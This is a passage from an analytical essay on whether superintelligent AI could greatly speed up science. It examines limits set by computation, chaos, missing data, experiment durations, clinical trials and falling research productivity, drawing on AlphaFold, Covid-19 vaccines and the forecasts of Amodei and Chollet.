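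Other work from 2026 has similar results. *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps* (Carvalho, Marif and colleagues, 2026) used machine learning to correct the gaps calculated with two common functionals. It reports values close to experiment and accuracy close to that of GW or hybrid calculations, with far less computation. *Beyond the Ground State* (Trushin and Kühne, 2026) tested predictions of the energy needed to excite an electron in 12 small molecules. For one main type of excitation, Skala's average error was 0.17 eV, compared with 0.41 to 0.51 eV for three conventional functionals. But an older hybrid functional was more accurate than Skala when the excitation moved an electron from one part of a molecule to another.

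Machine learning has improved accuracy without requiring more computation, so titotal's account is out of date on this point. For band gaps, though, it has mostly made methods that need little computation as accurate as those that need much more, and errors are still well above 1%. For some materials nobody could check a claim of 1% accuracy, because the published values disagree by more than that. Pototschnig and colleagues mention two values for the gap of boron arsenide, 1.46 and 1.82 eV.

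A calculation can be useful even when it is much less accurate than that. Physicists often start with thousands of candidate materials, discard most of them after a rough calculation, apply a more accurate one to the rest, and make only the last few. Suppose 10 of 10,000 candidates would work. If a calculation correctly identifies nine of these but also wrongly includes 10% of the others, researchers have about 1,000 materials to make and test. If it wrongly includes only 1%, they have about 110. Better computation can therefore eliminate most of the experiments in a search, but researchers still have to test the remaining candidates.

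### Chaos and computational irreducibility

Some systems are hard to predict even with the exact equations and a fast way to solve them. One example is a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 in which each number x is followed by 4x(1 − x). A sequence that starts at 0.3 continues with 0.84 and 0.5376. One that starts at 0.300001 stays close to it at first, and after ten steps the two are at 0.0434 and 0.0430. After twenty steps they are at 0.942 and 0.033. The error roughly doubles with each step, so measuring the starting number a million times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about 20 steps.

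This sensitivity to small errors is called chaos, and the weather is the best-known example. Errors in measurements of today's atmosphere grow until, after about two weeks, a detailed forecast is hardly better than the seasonal average. Neural networks now rival conventional simulations at forecasts of up to about ten days and need much less computing, but they have not removed this limit. Chaos still allows other kinds of prediction, such as averages. In the example above, the numbers average 0.5 in the long run for almost any starting point. A drug designer likewise needs to know what a large number of molecules will do on average, not the path of each one.

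Wolfram's computational irreducibility is the idea that nobody can always predict what a system will do without working through each step. It would apply even to someone who knew the starting point perfectly. To look for shortcuts, he trained a neural network on 32 million runs of a cellular automaton and had it continue new ones. It handled simple patterns well but got complicated ones only roughly right. Another network learned to predict how three bodies move under one another's gravity, and it too did worse as the paths became more complicated. Wolfram takes this as further evidence that the three-body problem is irreducible, but the evidence is weak because a better network might find a shortcut that this modest one missed. He also says that even an irreducible system has "pockets" of predictable behaviour, and he expects AI to find some that people have missed.

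Even where no shortcut exists, a simulation may save time over an experiment if the computer gets through the steps faster than the real system does. Astronomers can calculate centuries of planetary motion in seconds. For molecules, the computer is usually slower. A typical protein simulation advances about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) per step, so it needs 500 billion steps to cover one millisecond. Observing a real protein for a millisecond is much quicker, if an instrument can record what it does.

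### Facts that no equation contains

A perfect calculation would still describe only the system that someone specified. As titotal points out, nobody can state the exact band gap of a particular block of silicon without knowing its temperature, pressure and impurities. Even one phosphorus atom per million silicon atoms multiplies the number of free electrons by several million at room temperature. Patients differ in far more ways than blocks of silicon, including their genes, past infections and the other medicines they take, and their records include only some of these differences.

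The essay gives a more extreme example, in which an AI has to guess an employee's password after a week of chatting with him. If the password is the name of his first cat, and a stranger named the cat before his parents adopted it, nothing in the conversation is likely to point to the name. The AI could use ordinary statistics to rule out unlikely names, but after that only new information would help.

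Information of this sort is often quick to get. A laboratory can measure the impurities in a piece of silicon in a day, and a blood test takes hours. Missing information slows research down badly only when it results from a long process, such as the effect of a drug after twenty years.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, is the strongest counterexample to the premise. The shape a protein folds into largely determines what it does, but simulating the folding atom by atom is usually far too slow, for the reason just given. Biologists have long found the shapes by experiment instead, often by growing a crystal of the protein and scattering X-rays off it, which could take months or years per protein.

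In 2020 AlphaFold took part in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of an atom. The next best method's error was almost three times as large. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times the number laboratories had determined.

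AlphaFold learned to do this from roughly 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists have been filling since 1971, rather than by solving the equations of physics faster. At a common estimate of $100,000 per structure, those measurements cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold also used the sequences of related proteins from many species. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other, so the sequences contain clues about which parts of the chain lie close together.

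Several conditions made this possible. The archive was large, fairly clean and open to everyone. The required output, a position for each atom, was well defined. CASP gave researchers a reliable way to check whether a new method worked. Evolution probably also helped, since an organism needs its proteins to fold reliably, which may make natural proteins easier to predict than random chains.

A reader of the essay suggested that AlphaFold had refuted the band-gap argument. titotal replied that it showed only that people had underestimated how accurately one particular problem could be solved, and that problems in other fields may be harder. Both have a point. AlphaFold shows that a protein's final shape can be predicted even when simulating how it folds is hopeless. But it relied on the results of half a century of experiments, and few other questions in biology have an archive like that.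 Wolfram adds that its predictions often match experiment less well for proteins with complicated structures, and that nobody can say how well it would do on random sequences.

### Models of whole cells

Researchers have tried to repeat this success with models of whole cells, sometimes called virtual cells. They train large neural networks on measurements of gene activity in millions of cells, hoping to predict the effect of switching a gene on or off. If the predictions were reliable, they could replace an enormous number of experiments, since the roughly 20,000 human genes form some 200 million possible pairs.

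Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven such models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. In one test they used data on leukaemia cells in which other researchers had boosted the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. They gave the models the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, and had them predict the results for the other half. For comparison, they used a simple method that adds the two genes' separate effects on a logarithmic scale. If boosting gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and boosting gene B triples it, this method predicts that boosting both will increase it sixfold.

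All seven models made larger errors than this simple addition. They were also no better than a method that always predicts no change at finding cases where two genes together do something unexpected. A more sophisticated model ought to be valuable here, because addition can't reveal such cases. In tests on single genes that were not boosted or suppressed in the training data, none of the models consistently beat a simple linear formula, or even the average of the training results.

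The comparison used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines and mostly from cancer cells, but other groups have found similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at Pfizer, report in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that their own simple method outperformed the leading deep-learning models. In *Systema*, simple averages did about as well as three established models across ten datasets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* extends the finding to a related task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a familiar stimulus.

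*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, describes several newer comparisons that use measures of success on which the large models do better, and says "the jury is still out". Researchers still disagree about how to score a prediction, whereas in protein folding they had settled on a measure long before AlphaFold.

Part of the difficulty is the data. The usual way of measuring gene activity destroys the cell, so nobody can compare the same cell before and after a change. Most of the training data also come from undisturbed cells, which show which genes tend to be active together but not which of them cause the others to change. In the single-gene tests of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, a linear formula consistently beat all the other approaches after learning from one or two thousand separate experiments in which researchers had suppressed single genes.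 Those experiments helped the formula more than observations of millions of undisturbed cells helped the large models. A superintelligence would probably design a better model, and it would not need to test all 200 million gene pairs if the effects follow general patterns, but it would still need enough new experiments to find those patterns.

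## How long experiments take and how far that time can be cut

The third premise of the difficulty argument, that experiments have a minimum duration, matters whenever existing data and calculation are not enough.

### Waits set by nature and waits set by people

Experiments in biology are slow partly because researchers have to wait for cells to divide and animals to grow. Niko McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* gives some typical times. The gut bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in good conditions, and human cells divide about once a day. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into living cells, which nearly every project in molecular biology requires, takes up to a week. Mice can breed at about two months old and carry their young for three weeks, so combining several altered genes in one animal takes many months. A study of how mice age takes two or three years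 because mice live that long.

Lifespan experiments take much longer in longer-lived animals. In the late 1980s two American teams began testing whether eating less prolongs the lives of rhesus monkeys, and some of the monkeys were still alive 25 years later. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer, a news site that covers AI, that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of primate lifespan. To find out whether cancer patients stay in remission for five years, researchers have to follow them for that long. Large instruments also take years to build. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first beam went round it in 2008.

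The biologist Ran Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that institutions also delay research. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and most proposals need years of revision first. Ethics committees, biosafety offices and university lawyers each take months. Recruiting volunteers for a clinical study takes years, and so can revising a paper for a journal.

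A superintelligence with its own money would not have to apply for grants or wait for journals. It would still need permission to experiment on people, unless it ignored the law, and the number of patients with a rare disease would still limit the size of its trials. But much of Blekhman's list describes ways of organising research that people could change.

Blekhman's best example is Capable, a San Francisco start-up, which announced that its laboratory can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, had its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from rebuilding the laboratory, not from the AI. That seems right, but it also means that most of the usual delay between design and data was not biological.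 The company still has to wait for effects that take a month to appear.

### Amdahl's law

Blekhman explains the effect of such waits with Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show how little a program gains from extra processors if part of it has to run in sequence. Speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to that part's share of the total time:

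S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that gets faster, s is how many times faster that part gets, and S is the speedup of the whole process. In Blekhman's example, reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, and AI makes them 100 times faster. The project then takes 95.05% of its original time, so a three-year project would finish about eight weeks early. If those steps took no time at all, it would finish only a day or so sooner than that.

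The 5% is only illustrative, and it leaves out a lot of work that AI could also do. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) distinguishes deep insight from routine labour, such as weeks of cleaning data, writing simple code and documenting results. An AI that took over this labour too would speed up a larger share of the project. The share also varies between fields. In the economic model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the remaining bottlenecks. A multiplier estimated for software design is therefore weak evidence of how much AI would speed up work on cancer treatment.

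In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole by less. Their example is a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times faster than the horse would cut the trip to 72 minutes, making it only 2.5 times faster. But they expect very fast thinkers to notice the remaining wait and work on shortening it.

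Suppose a ten-year project consists of four years of thought and six years of experiments that must follow one another. The time for experiments is the number of rounds multiplied by the length of each round, so improvements to the two multiply:

| What changes | Thought | Experiments | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | 1 |
| Thought becomes instant | 0 | 6 years | 6 years | 1.7 |
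| Half as many rounds are also enough | 0 | 3 years | 3 years | 3.3 |
| Each round is also twice as fast | 0 | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 6.7 |

Most of the gain comes from the last two rows, which Blekhman's calculation holds fixed. A tenfold speedup would require cutting the experiments from six years to one. The faster rapid-discovery scenarios would require far larger cuts. Thirty years of research with the same proportions includes 18 years, or 216 months, of experiments, so fitting it into one month would mean cutting their duration by a factor of 216.

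### Six ways to wait less

Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways to shorten the wait for experimental results. People have already used all six, so there is some evidence of how well they work.

One way to save time is to reuse old data. Dattani and Trefethen tell the story of xanomeline in their podcast episode *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines*. Researchers tested the drug against Alzheimer's disease in the 1990s. It didn't slow the patients' mental decline, but they had fewer hallucinations and delusions, which suggested that it might treat schizophrenia. It also caused vomiting and stomach pain, and the developers shelved it. Other researchers eventually realised that it was acting on similar receptors in the brain and the gut, and combined it with trospium, which blocks its action outside the brain. American regulators approved the combination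 in 2024. Trospium was already on sale in Europe in the 1990s, so a better reasoner might have thought of the combination decades earlier, but would still have needed new trials to show that it worked.

University of Cambridge's *AI can accelerate search for more effective Alzheimer's medicines* describes a more recent case, in which researchers used an AI model to divide the participants in an Alzheimer's trial into slow and fast progressors, then examined the drug's effect on each. According to ScienceBlog, they calculated that a trial limited to slow progressors would need 82 patients per group instead of 762. Recruiting fewer patients is much quicker, but they still have to take the drug for long enough to show a difference. Because the researchers found the pattern after the trial had ended, it also needs to be confirmed in a new one.

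Another way to save time is to find a faster test that predicts the result of the slow one. In 1901 the Wright brothers' glider produced much less lift than they had expected from published tables. They made a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 model wings in about two months, instead of building one full-size glider after another. Their next glider flew well. The method worked because air flows over a small wing much as it does over a large one, but cancer cells in a dish are a much poorer model of a patient.

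Tests can also run in parallel if none depends on another's result. The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 with the aim of reading the three billion letters of human DNA, was well suited to this because laboratories could read different stretches at once. Yudkowsky and Soares use the project as their main example of people removing bottlenecks. The organisers planned for 15 years and $3 billion, and finished two years early and $300 million under budget. They mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment.

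The Human Genome Project finished in 13 years instead of 15, a speedup of only 15%, because the better machines arrived late. Later projects benefited more. According to McCarty, the price of sequencing one human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. But the Human Genome Project collected a known kind of data, and researchers could count the letters left to read. McCarty writes that biologists can now read DNA far better than they can understand it. They often don't know what to look for in the sequences, or which genes to edit to make a cell do what they want.

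Parallel work could save even more time across projects than within them. A five-year trial of one drug rarely has to wait for a trial of another, so with enough laboratories and volunteers, an AI could simultaneously start every study that doesn't depend on earlier results. Thirty years of medical research might then take as long as its longest chain of studies that each depend on the one before. Nobody knows how long that chain is, and there may not be enough volunteers.

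A related approach is to answer several questions with one experiment. In March 2020 British researchers began the RECOVERY trial, which compared several existing drugs for Covid-19 with a shared control group. Three months later they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The trial was fast partly because its outcome, death within 28 days, was known soon after each patient enrolled.

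Yudkowsky and Soares imagine faster equipment, such as a bacterium that makes many drugs at once and takes instructions by radio. Nobody has built one, and doing so would take experiments. Smaller improvements are available now. McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli* with *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes. This would roughly halve the time it takes to grow a culture, but it doesn't help with questions about human cells.

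Finally, engineers can skip a test by building something that works whatever the answer is. A GPS test satellite launched in 1977 carried a clock with a relativity correction that engineers could switch on from the ground. They left it off for 20 days, found that the clock ran fast by an amount within 1% of what Einstein's theory predicted, and switched it on. Yudkowsky and Soares cite GPS as an example, though they say the satellites carried two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. Designing for every answer is practical when there are two possible answers and a switch can cover both. A device with ten uncertain parts, each of which might behave in two ways, would have to work in all 1,024 combinations.

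### The Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best-known case of fast medical research, and both sides of this debate can cite them. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, a trial with 30,000 people began in July, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Design took two of the 342 days between the genome's publication and the vaccine's authorisation, so designing the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1%.

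The other 340 days were already far less time than a vaccine usually takes. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Companies overlapped stages they normally carry out one after another. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work, another way of preparing for several outcomes.

The remaining steps were harder to shorten. Volunteers needed two injections four weeks apart, and then the researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch the virus. In their first analysis, in November, they counted 95 infections, 90 of them in the placebo group. Regulators also wanted about two months of safety data after the second injection. Researchers could have shortened the wait for infections by deliberately infecting volunteers, as some proposed, but that would have been risky when no reliable treatment existed.

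### Trial and error in engineering

*Contra EY*, a 2022 LessWrong post that disputes Yudkowsky's account of AI takeover, is more pessimistic. It argues from the history of technology that an AI, however intelligent, would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people for its supplies. The post accepts that some projects have moved very fast. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna produced its first batch of vaccine 45 days after the virus's genome appeared. But such projects relied on decades of earlier work, including 36 years of mRNA research for the vaccine. New kinds of technology took much longer. By the post's count, it took 27 years to get from the Wright brothers' first work to mass-produced aircraft, 63 years to get from an early submarine to the first that sank a warship, and at least 30 years for LEDs to become useful for lighting.

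These figures show how long people took, not how long the experiments required. For much of that time, few people were working on the problem, they lacked money, or nobody had had the right idea. The first atomic bomb exploded less than seven years after physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, after the United States had made it a priority. The post counts 40 years because it starts from Einstein's theory of relativity. The Wrights' wind tunnel also shows that even pioneers can replace some trial and error with better tests.

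The post is more convincing when it describes the steps in a factory. It quotes a commenter who says that even highly automated factories make only a specific set of products, and that people have to adjust the machines, bring in materials and move unfinished work between lines. A new computer chip takes 14 to 24 weeks to get through an existing plant. The commenter can easily imagine a superintelligence shortening this, and asks whether it could get down to ten weeks or to one. But it would need faster machines, which would first have to be made in today's factories.

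In *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) think medicine has a similar problem on a larger scale, mainly because the world economy is too small to provide the infrastructure that transformative treatments would need. If they are right, medicine would speed up only as fast as AI could expand the rest of the economy, which involves a lot of construction.

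### Why new drugs take so long

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 is meant to prove that it does in a large group. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, which uses data from 2000 to 2015, finds that 13.8% of the programmes that enter Phase 1 end in approval. Two earlier estimates were 10.4% and 9.6%, and the difference may come from how the newer study fills in missing trials. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* reports that in the analysis behind the 9.6% figure, only 30.7% of candidates got through Phase 2. If all of them had, and nothing else had changed, the overall approval rate would have been about 31%.

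One reason for the failures is that researchers often don't know which molecule in the body a drug should act on. In *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, Greka (2026) considers this the main constraint on new medicines. Her team spent more than five years looking for the right target for an inherited kidney disease. AlphaFold then helped them design a candidate drug unusually quickly, but design had not been the main source of delay.

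David Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, is more dismissive. In *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026), he says that language models are "not particularly good" at biology or chemistry questions, and that predicting protein structures is one of perhaps a thousand kinds of problem in drug discovery. His company uses AlphaFold, and he expects progress from many other narrow models like it. His criticism of language models is about the AI of early 2026 and may not apply to later systems. The variety of problems would matter for a superintelligence too, if most of them have no archive of measurements to learn from.

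Jacob Trefethen gives a shorter list in his podcast with Saloni Dattani, describing a view he thinks is common among practising scientists. The main bottlenecks on this view are side effects and toxicity, the expense of trials, the manufacture of new kinds of treatment, and health systems that don't get drugs to the people who need them. Better prediction could help most with toxicity. The others depend more on money, factories and politics.

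### Better drugs and faster trials

In February 2026 Amodei told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that AI would greatly speed up drug discovery and that the approval process would get backed up. He also suggested that trials might take about a year once AI designed better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that he has confused a trial's chance of success with its length. A better drug is more likely to pass its trial, but the trial takes just as long, because researchers still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the outcome.

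Teslo's main example is osteoporosis. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, and drug effects in these rats predict effects in people so well that 83.7% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, against 57.8% for all diseases. Yet only two new drugs are in late-stage development. Fractures are rare even in people at high risk, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Teslo attributes the lack of investment to this cost. Cheap older drugs that work fairly well probably put investors off too, but these trials are still long despite reliable predictions from rats.

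Teslo's distinction holds for any single trial, but the wait for a cure also includes the failed attempts before it. If each candidate has a 10% chance of success and a company tests them one at a time, it needs ten attempts on average, compared with two if the chance is 50%. Better candidates could therefore bring a cure forward by many years even if every trial took as long as it does now.

A much more effective drug can also be tested in a smaller or shorter trial, as Amodei argued in a June 2026 essay. Suppose that 5% of untreated patients break a bone within three years. Researchers would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, a drug that prevents a fifth of these fractures. They would need only about 280 in each group if the drug prevented four-fifths of them. Or they could keep 6,700 in each group and see the difference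 after about seven weeks, if the drug worked at once.

Osteoporosis drugs take months to strengthen bone, and small or short trials miss side effects. If a side effect occurs in one person in 1,000, a trial with 280 patients taking the drug has only about a one-in-four chance of including a single case. A three-year trial of any size will miss a harm that takes ten years to develop. Teslo accepts that researchers can stop a trial early when a drug is overwhelmingly effective, but doesn't think this solves the problem in general.

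Amodei writes that drugs usually take seven to eight years to go from entering the regulatory process to approval, in both the United States and Europe. He attributes part of this to rules written on the assumption that a new drug probably won't work and may well be dangerous. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, or simulated control groups in place of some patients. Teslo would rather have more early trials and start them sooner. In Australia, sponsors of most early-stage trials need approval from an ethics committee but only have to notify the regulator. People in the industry told her they can begin giving drugs to patients there about twice as fast as in the United States.

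A reader of Teslo's essay objected on the Asimov Press site that the slow feedback of today's trials has little bearing on Amodei's forecast for biology, since better simulations or laboratory-grown organs might replace some trials. They might, but someone would first have to check the replacements against trials in patients, just as Kelly said simulated cells would have to be checked against real ones.

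### Biomarkers

Amodei and Teslo both want trials to rely more on surrogate endpoints. These are measurements, such as bone density or tumour size, that predict whether a patient will benefit and change sooner than the outcome itself. They already affect which diseases companies work on. According to a 2015 study that Teslo cites, American regulators accepted surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours.

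A surrogate can also mislead. After a heart attack, people with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. When researchers ran a trial that counted deaths, 63 of the 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats but caused more deaths, so regulators want evidence from trials that changing a surrogate also changes the outcome.

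Transformer's article points out that this makes the plan circular. AI could help validate markers that would shorten trials, but it would have to learn from trials that ran at the old speed. How much this matters depends on the disease. For osteoporosis, the trials already existed, but Teslo still describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as an endpoint. She blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque regulatory process. A capable AI with access to all the data might have done the analysis in days.

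Ageing is harder because there are no such trials to learn from. Biologists can estimate a person's age from chemical marks on their DNA, but nobody has shown that drugs which lower the estimate make people live longer. Teslo expects a trial that could show this to take decades. A trial with very old volunteers might be much quicker. Roughly one in ten people in their late eighties dies within a year, so a one-year trial with about 3,200 of them in each group could detect a drug that prevented a fifth of those deaths. But if a drug works only when people start taking it at fifty, a superintelligence would have to wait for them to grow old.

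## Whether more intelligence keeps speeding up discovery

A superintelligence can keep thinking while an experiment runs. The fourth premise of the difficulty argument is that this extra thinking helps less and less. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei accepts part of this premise but still forecasts very fast progress.

### Amodei's middle position

Amodei assumes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects the prediction that it would transform the world within seconds or days, because he thinks building hardware and running biological experiments would take time. He also rejects the prediction that it would add very little because data and social institutions limit the speed of progress. He says he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of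 very clever people would make much faster progress.

Amodei looks for an answer between the two by borrowing the economists' idea of marginal returns. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. He wants people to ask how much a task would gain from more intelligence, and how soon, if everything else stayed the same. He lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and people's habits hinder some changes. And physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

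He thinks most of these obstacles can weaken with time. An AI could develop a cell culture that replaces an animal experiment, speed up the construction of a bigger particle accelerator, or help create places where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy. So he expects the obstacles to matter most at the start.

He forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". This would include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan. He adds in a footnote that researchers might double the lifespan in that time without yet knowing it, conceding Kelly's point about ageing.

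He is even open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both would be speedups of at least 100 times. The difference comes from serial experiments. If every major project needs three years of them, a thousand projects could all finish in the third year, but none could finish in the first.

McCarty wrote his essay on laboratory methods in response to Amodei, who he thinks mostly passes over the tools biologists would need first. He points out that nobody can tell whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it. He also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining one of its projects. Rodriques concludes that a laboratory robot would have to notice an unexpected oily film in a dish.

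Amodei responds to such objections that he means a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and runs them through robots or human assistants, not just a program that analyses data. A very good biologist might have suspected the gasket within a week, but a person or a camera would still have had to look at the dish.

### The case for ten times as many discoveries

The forecast depends on Amodei's estimate that major discoveries, made about once a year, arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. These discoveries are often new techniques for measuring or altering living things. He thinks they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

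The first is that a tiny number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Karl Deisseroth and Edward Boyden, for instance, worked together on optogenetics, a way to make neurons fire by shining light on them, and each later led the development of another important method for imaging tissue. If 100 major discoveries were distributed at random among 100,000 biologists, there would be only about a 5% chance that anybody made two. But an early success brings money, equipment and good students, so people who succeed twice may have had better resources the second time. Lists of great discoverers also leave out equally clever people who spent their careers on ideas that failed.

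Amodei also argues that many discoveries could have come years earlier. His main example is the gene-editing method CRISPR, but its history supports him less than he suggests. He writes that biologists had known of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, and took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. In fact, the Japanese researchers who noticed an odd repeating pattern in the DNA of *E. coli* in 1987 reported that they didn't know what it was for. Three groups first reported in 2005 that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested an immune system. They needed large databases of DNA sequences to find these matches, and in 1987 those databases were tiny. Researchers then took seven more years, and several experiments that built on one another, to show in 2012 that they could direct the system's cutting enzyme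 at DNA of their choice.

A superintelligence might have greatly shortened those last seven years and found the match with viruses somewhat sooner. It could hardly have saved all 25 years, because in 1987 the repeats were one of many unexplained features of bacterial DNA. They seem an obvious place to search for a tool only in hindsight.

Lack of support has delayed other discoveries. Katalin Karikó, whose research helped make mRNA vaccines possible, struggled for years to get grants, and the University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995. Amodei adds that successful projects often began as afterthoughts with little money, and concludes that ingenuity must matter more than resources. An AI that judged ideas better than grant committees could help. But few people write about the poorly funded projects that came to nothing, so famous successes are weak evidence of how often an idea that looks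 unpromising deserves support.

Finally, Amodei thinks that many of these discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so AIs could pursue a large number at once. But several discoveries on his list depended on others. Biologists worked out what CRISPR does by comparing DNA sequences, so they needed sequencing first. The designers of the leading Covid-19 vaccines relied on detailed structures of related coronavirus proteins, obtained with electron microscopes. There are surely many independent projects at any one time, but a century of biology also contains long chains in which one tool led to the next.

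Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess, and his examples make it plausible but do little to support the specific number. Economists have tested more directly whether adding talented researchers speeds up discovery, by measuring the results in countries that have been adding them for decades.

### Falling research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat economic growth as research effort multiplied by research productivity, the progress made per unit of effort. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the 2017 version, Bloom and colleagues calculate that research productivity in this field fell by 6.8% a year, which means it halved about every ten years.

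They found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at similar rates for medical research on cancer and heart disease. New fields might make up for declines in old ones, so they also looked at the whole American economy. Since the 1930s, research effort there had risen 23-fold and research productivity had fallen 41-fold. The science blog Nintil mentions a later study that applied the same method outside the United States and found a similar result.

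Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the working paper, disputes the measure on the grounds that it is odd to treat constant exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first one did. If 18 times as many people achieve that, each adds nearly two million times as much as each of their predecessors did. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, and write that in some ways a more accurate title would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

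For rapid-discovery scenarios, how much research a century of progress requires matters more than which unit is right. If the world's research effort kept growing by 4% a year without AI, roughly the American rate since the 1930s, the next hundred years would contain as much research as about 1,240 years at today's level. To fit that into one decade, AIs and people together would have to do about 124 times as much research each year as the world does now. An estimate that ignored falling productivity would be only ten times. The required increase would be even greater than 124 times if researchers working at the same time get in one another's way.

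Drug development is an even worse case. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about 80-fold. They named the trend Eroom's law. It challenges the optimistic view because the tools of drug research improved enormously over the same period. Chemists became able to make and test far more compounds, and biologists could read DNA far faster.

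Some of the causes have little to do with the difficulty of science. Scannell and his colleagues blamed stricter regulation, careless spending and an overreliance on mass screening. They also pointed out that a new drug has to improve on the good, cheap ones already on the market. The decline stopped around 2010, and Scannell and others later credited the recovery partly to better information about which molecules in the body to target. That is encouraging for Amodei, since a more intelligent researcher might be much better at choosing targets.

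Another cause of the decline may not apply to AI. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who worked with Bloom) showed that inventors were older at their first patent and worked in larger teams than before. He argued, in Bloom and colleagues' summary, that people have to learn more and more before they can add anything new. An AI needs to learn a subject only once for every copy to know it, and one system can be expert in many fields. AI research could therefore be far more productive than the trend suggests if this burden of knowledge explains much of the decline, but AIs face the same problem as people if the main reason is that the easy ideas have already been found. Nobody has a good estimate of how much each contributes.

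### Chollet's argument from the history of science

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, used a similar trend to argue against an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) observes that science already improves itself, because each discovery gives later researchers better tools and understanding. The number of scientists and the power of their computers have also grown exponentially. Yet he thinks progress within each field has been roughly linear. He writes that physicists did not understand physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940, and that they may have advanced slightly less in those 50 years than in the 50 before.

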